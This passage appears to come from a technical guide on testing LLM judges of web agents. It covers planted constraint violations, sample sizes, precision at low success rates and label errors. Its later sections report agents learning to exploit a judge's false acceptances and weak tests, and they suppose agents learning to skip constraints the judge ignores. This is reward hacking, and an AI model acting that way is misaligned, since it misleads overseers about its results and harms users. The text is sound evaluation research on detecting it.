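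The same method works for other constraints.

| Constraint | What the agent did | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation deadline | Free until 7 March, five days before arrival | Free up to 4 days before arrival |
| Length of stay | 12 to 15 March, three nights | Four nights |
| Guest rating | 8.7 | At least 8.8 |
| Quantity | Twelve cans in the cart | Exactly ten cans |
| Superlative | Chose the cheapest room; the results also show a qualifying room rated 9.2 | The highest-rated room |

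For each case, the developer should record the verdict, the type of constraint, the number of constraints, the length of the trajectory and the size of the deviation. The developer can vary the number of constraints for the same booking, as in the earlier test of list length. Trajectory length is harder to separate from task difficulty. Adding pages from an unrelated search would lengthen the trajectory without changing the task, although a judge might detect that the pages don't belong.

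A rejection counts as a catch only if the judge rejected the booking because of the planted fault. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, the judge that checked each step flagged 257 of 300 faulty runs but named the wrong type of fault in 74 of them. If a judge gives no reasons, the developer can compare its rejection rates on the changed and unchanged versions.

### Published tests that plant faults

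Mohammadi's test changes the agent's work instead of the instruction. Each edit introduces a fault, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund. The test then replays the edited steps in the simulated system, which produces the responses, so nobody has to write them by hand. The test includes 50 runs for each of six fault types, plus 100 correct runs.

A judge based on an 8-billion-parameter model flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. Without those runs in the test, it would have looked excellent, because it caught 99% of the faults, more than any of the other four judges. Its F1 for detecting faults was 0.852, but flagging every run would earn about the same score because three-quarters of the runs were faulty.

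A judge's results can change even when its model and prompt don't. After an update to the software that ran the model, the judge that received only the request and final reply flagged 20% to 26% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, down from 34% to 76%. A developer should repeat the test after such an update.

The wording of a planted fault also affects whether a judge catches it. One type of fault added an invented promise to the agent's reply, using one of four sentences. The step-checking judge caught the sentence about a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A tester who used only one wording could have concluded that the judge caught every invented promise or almost none.

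*BabelJudge* (2026) describes nine ways to damage a correct trajectory, such as changing a number the agent passes to a tool or cutting the trajectory off halfway. The judge then picks the better of the damaged and original trajectories, and the test balances the order in which they appear. This shows whether the judge can detect the damage when it compares the two. It doesn't give a miss rate, because the judge never has to decide whether to accept the damaged trajectory.

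The swapped instructions in AgentHorizon are closer to the Lisbon test because only the instruction changes, not the recording. But two related tasks can differ by more than one number, so the size of the deviation is harder to control.

MCJudgeBench also includes edits that shouldn't change any label. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini paraphrase or reorder responses, then had people check that each constraint kept its label. They kept only 201 of 282 rewrites, mostly because some responses were too tightly constrained to rewrite meaningfully. Edits to an instruction that are meant to be harmless need the same check. Raising the Lisbon limit is safe, but changing "under €450" to "about €450" changes what the user asked for.

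Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi also had a 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 support cases. A rule-based checker and an outcome check found faults in 13 of the runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. All seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the case was resolved, which none of the planted ones did. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is a good reason to have people check a random sample of the real runs a judge accepts, as well as testing the judge on planted faults.

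### How many cases to test

If the true miss rate is about *p* and the developer wants to know it to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the number of violated cases needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a miss rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246.

| Violated cases | Margin around a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points |
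| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 246 | 5 points |
| 984 | 2.5 points |

These numbers apply to each group that the developer wants to measure separately. Five types of constraint would need 1,230 violated cases in total for a 5-point margin on each. With 50 cases per type, the test can still distinguish a 50% miss rate from a 10% miss rate, but it can't reliably distinguish 15% from 25%.

The formula also assumes independent cases, but versions of one booking that differ only in their limits are not independent. If the judge fails to find the tax on that booking's page, it may get several versions wrong for the same reason. The formula for effective votes in a panel of judges applies here too. If the judge's errors on five versions of a booking have a correlation of 0.5, the five count as only about 1.7 independent cases. A test with 246 such cases is then equivalent to one with 82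 independent cases, and the margin grows from 5 to nearly 9 points. Adding bookings therefore reduces the margin more than adding versions of the same booking.

A test that finds no errors still leaves some uncertainty. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but it could still wrongly reject as many as 3.6% of correct runs in the long run. At that rate, only 55% of its flags would be correct in a service where 5% of runs are faulty.

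### Precision when successes are rare

The test gives a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *r*. To work out how far to trust a success verdict, the developer also needs the agent's true success rate *s*:

precision = *s*(1 − *r*) / (*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*)

On the 140 web runs that Rosset and colleagues labelled themselves, WebJudge with o4-mini had a false acceptance rate of 22% and a false rejection rate of 33%. The table shows how a judge with those error rates would classify 1,000 runs by agents of different ability.

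| Agent's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 335 | 110 | 75% | 73% | 50% |
| 30% | 201 | 154 | 57% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 67 | 198 | 25% | 77% | 90% |

As successes become rarer, the judge's accuracy (how often it agrees with the true results) rises, but its precision (how often its success verdicts are correct) falls sharply. With the weakest agent, it judges about 77% of runs correctly, fewer than if it always answered "failure", and three in four of its success verdicts are wrong.

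Success rates this low do occur. In AGENTREWARDBENCH, experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time on WebArena and Llama 3.3 succeeded 9.2% of the time on WorkArena++. If the judge in the table kept the same error rates on both, its precision would be 79% for Claude and 24% for Llama.

False acceptances also make weak agents look closer to strong ones. The judge in the table would report a success rate of 35.5% for the agent that really succeeds 30% of the time and 26.5% for the one that really succeeds 10% of the time. If its error rates differ between agents, a judge can even rank the weaker agent higher. In a study by Lù and colleagues, experts gave a GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% on WebArena and a Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%, but a GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%.

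Whether a judge's error rates are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In their study of simulated retail support, Zhang and colleagues assign a value to each success and a loss to each false acceptance. Their formula counts a correct run as a success even if the judge rejects it, so it leaves out the harm of withholding correct work. Their judge stopped 83 false acceptances and withheld 16 correct runs. If we include that harm and ignore the judge's small running cost, the judge does more good than harm when a false acceptance is more than 16/83, or about a fifth, as harmful as a withheld success. With non-refundable bookings, accepting one for the wrong dates would probably harm the user far more than withholding a correct one.

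### When the human labels are wrong

These calculations assume that the developer knows which runs really succeeded. But the expert who re-read AGENTREWARDBENCH runs for Rosset and colleagues disputed 8 of 30 runs labelled as successes. In one, the agent had to open the listing whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a spring mattress listing whose image was a mobile screenshot.

Eight in 30 is 27%, but with so few runs the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. Some of the disputes may come from different guidelines rather than mistakes. The expert re-read only runs labelled as successes, so the sample excludes any that the original annotators wrongly labelled as failures.

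Labelling failed runs as successes makes strict judges look worse and lenient ones look better. If 27% of the labelled successes are failures, a perfect judge will appear to reject 27% of successes. A judge that accepts those failed runs will appear more precise than it is. If 27% of the labelled successes it accepted were failures, a reported precision of 70% would really be about 51%.

A test with planted violations depends less on human labels, because a developer who lowers the price limit to €420 knows that a €430 booking exceeds it. But wrong labels can still distort the test. If the original booking is labeled as compliant but has the wrong cancellation deadline, a judge that rejects it is correct, but the test counts a false rejection. Lowering the price limit then adds a second fault. The judge can reject the booking for its deadline without noticing the price, which makes its miss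 rate look too low.

At least two people should check every constraint against the original run and record where they found the evidence. Annotators may also agree more when they label each constraint separately than when they give an overall verdict. MCJudgeBench's three annotators had pairwise kappas of 0.81 to 0.93 on a shared tenth of the data, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 for overall verdicts on the web runs from Browserbase. But text is easier to check than web runs, so the label format may explain only part of the difference.

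Removing disputed runs makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, since people tend to disagree about near misses. A developer can keep the disputed runs and report the judge's results on them separately.

### What a missed violation does in training

Judges' mistakes have longer-lasting effects when their verdicts decide what an agent learns. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) keeps a trajectory for training only if a judge marks it "Successful". The judge receives the actions, the agent's reasoning, the final accessibility tree, and the first and last screenshots. In the Lisbon run, where only screenshot 31 shows the tax and the cancellation deadline, this judge might not see either.

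Such a filter's precision is the share of good examples in the training data. With the error rates in the table above and an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, 43% of the retained runs would be failures. Many would probably be near misses, since a judge is more likely to accept a room whose deadline is slightly too early than a room in the wrong city.

The other method turns verdicts into rewards. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, trained computer-use agents with a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its actions, is

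advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent attempts the Lisbon booking eight times. The table compares a judge that makes no mistakes with one that never notices when a cancellation deadline is one day too early.

| Attempts | Advantage, accurate judge | Advantage, judge that misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 fully correct | +1.73 | +0.77 |
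| 3 with the deadline a day too early | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 3 plainly wrong | −0.58 | −1.29 |

With the second judge, training reinforces the near misses as much as the correct bookings, and it reinforces the correct bookings less than half as strongly as with the first judge. If the agent later stops making the obvious mistakes, all eight attempts get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. The task then provides no further training signal, even if most of the agent's bookings still have the wrong deadline.

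Random errors do less harm in training than consistently missing one type of fault. If a judge accepts 67% of successes and 22% of every kind of failure, a correct booking still earns 0.45 more reward on average than a wrong one. Training is slower, but it still rewards the agent for getting the deadline right. If the judge always misses deadline errors, that difference disappears. For training, the miss rate for each type of constraint can therefore matter more than the overall false acceptance rate.

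### Measured effects on trained agents

The clearest published figures come from Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. They trained UI-TARS, a computer-use agent, on verdicts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small judge that received only the instruction and the last screenshot. They compared the raw verdicts with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

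Here the verdict is 1 or 0, and *a* and *r* are the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates on a separate set of tasks. The table shows the agents' success rates on three benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
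| Raw verdicts, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

When each operating system had its own agent, training on raw verdicts raised the average success rate by 7.5 points, and the correction added another 5.1. When one agent handled all three systems, the correction added only 1.6 points. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw verdicts slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but their results show gains of 10.2 and 13.5 points.

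An imperfect judge can therefore still improve an agent. The experiment doesn't isolate the harm from false acceptances, because the correction adjusts for both kinds of error at once. It is also unclear why the correction helps, since it only replaces the two possible rewards, 0 and 1, with two other fixed numbers for each operating system. Sumyk and Kosovan note that this makes no difference to this kind of training in theory, although it can affect stability in practice. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

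The correction can't restore a constraint that the judge overlooks. A booking with the wrong deadline and a fully correct one both get a verdict of 1, so they also get the same corrected reward.

*ZeroGUI* reports a more direct comparison, in which false acceptances harmed training more than false rejections did. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent learns what to do from rewarded runs and gets less specific guidance from unrewarded ones. To avoid false acceptances, they gave their judge every screenshot, withheld the agent's own responses, and polled the judge several times. In the strictest version, a run earns a reward only if every vote is "success". On OSWorld, training raised two agents' success rates by 14% and 63% relative to their starting rates. Those gains come from the whole training method, so they don't measure the effect of false acceptances.

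Experiments in other fields show larger failures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learned a simulated nut-assembly task from a vision-language model's verdicts. Its reward rose during training, but it never completed the task, because it had learned to exploit false acceptances. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a model to write code, using some problems whose tests were too weak to catch wrong solutions. Performance got worse, and the paper suggests the model had learned to ignore unusual cases the tests didn't cover. Wrongly rejecting correct code also did harm, so developers can't safely ignore false rejections.

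### The expected effect on neglected constraints

An agent trained by a judge that overlooks cancellation deadlines may learn not to check them, because opening the cancellation terms takes extra steps and doesn't increase the reward. The coding result makes this plausible, but no one seems to have measured it for web agents. The published experiments report overall success rates, which could rise while the agent breaks one type of constraint more often.

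A direct experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a judge that checks every constraint and the other with a judge that ignores cancellation deadlines. People or a program would then count how often each agent broke each constraint. If the second agent broke the deadline constraint more often but did equally well on everything else, the judge's omission would be the likely cause.

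Training the judge on its own typical mistakes could also help. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on computer-use runs from four platforms and found that they failed mainly by accepting incomplete tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. It also trained its own judges to avoid false acceptances, and they matched commercial judges at a small fraction of the cost of the strongest ones. This training improves the verdicts, but the result doesn't show how much better an agent trained on them would be.

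A judge that passes the planted test before training may still fail later. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that the judge's error rates can change as the agent improves and reaches different pages. As obvious failures become rarer, near misses may make up more of the failures that remain. A developer should repeat the test with recent runs and regularly have people check a random sample of accepted runs. If the reward keeps rising but people confirm a shrinking share of the sampled runs, the agent may be learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.
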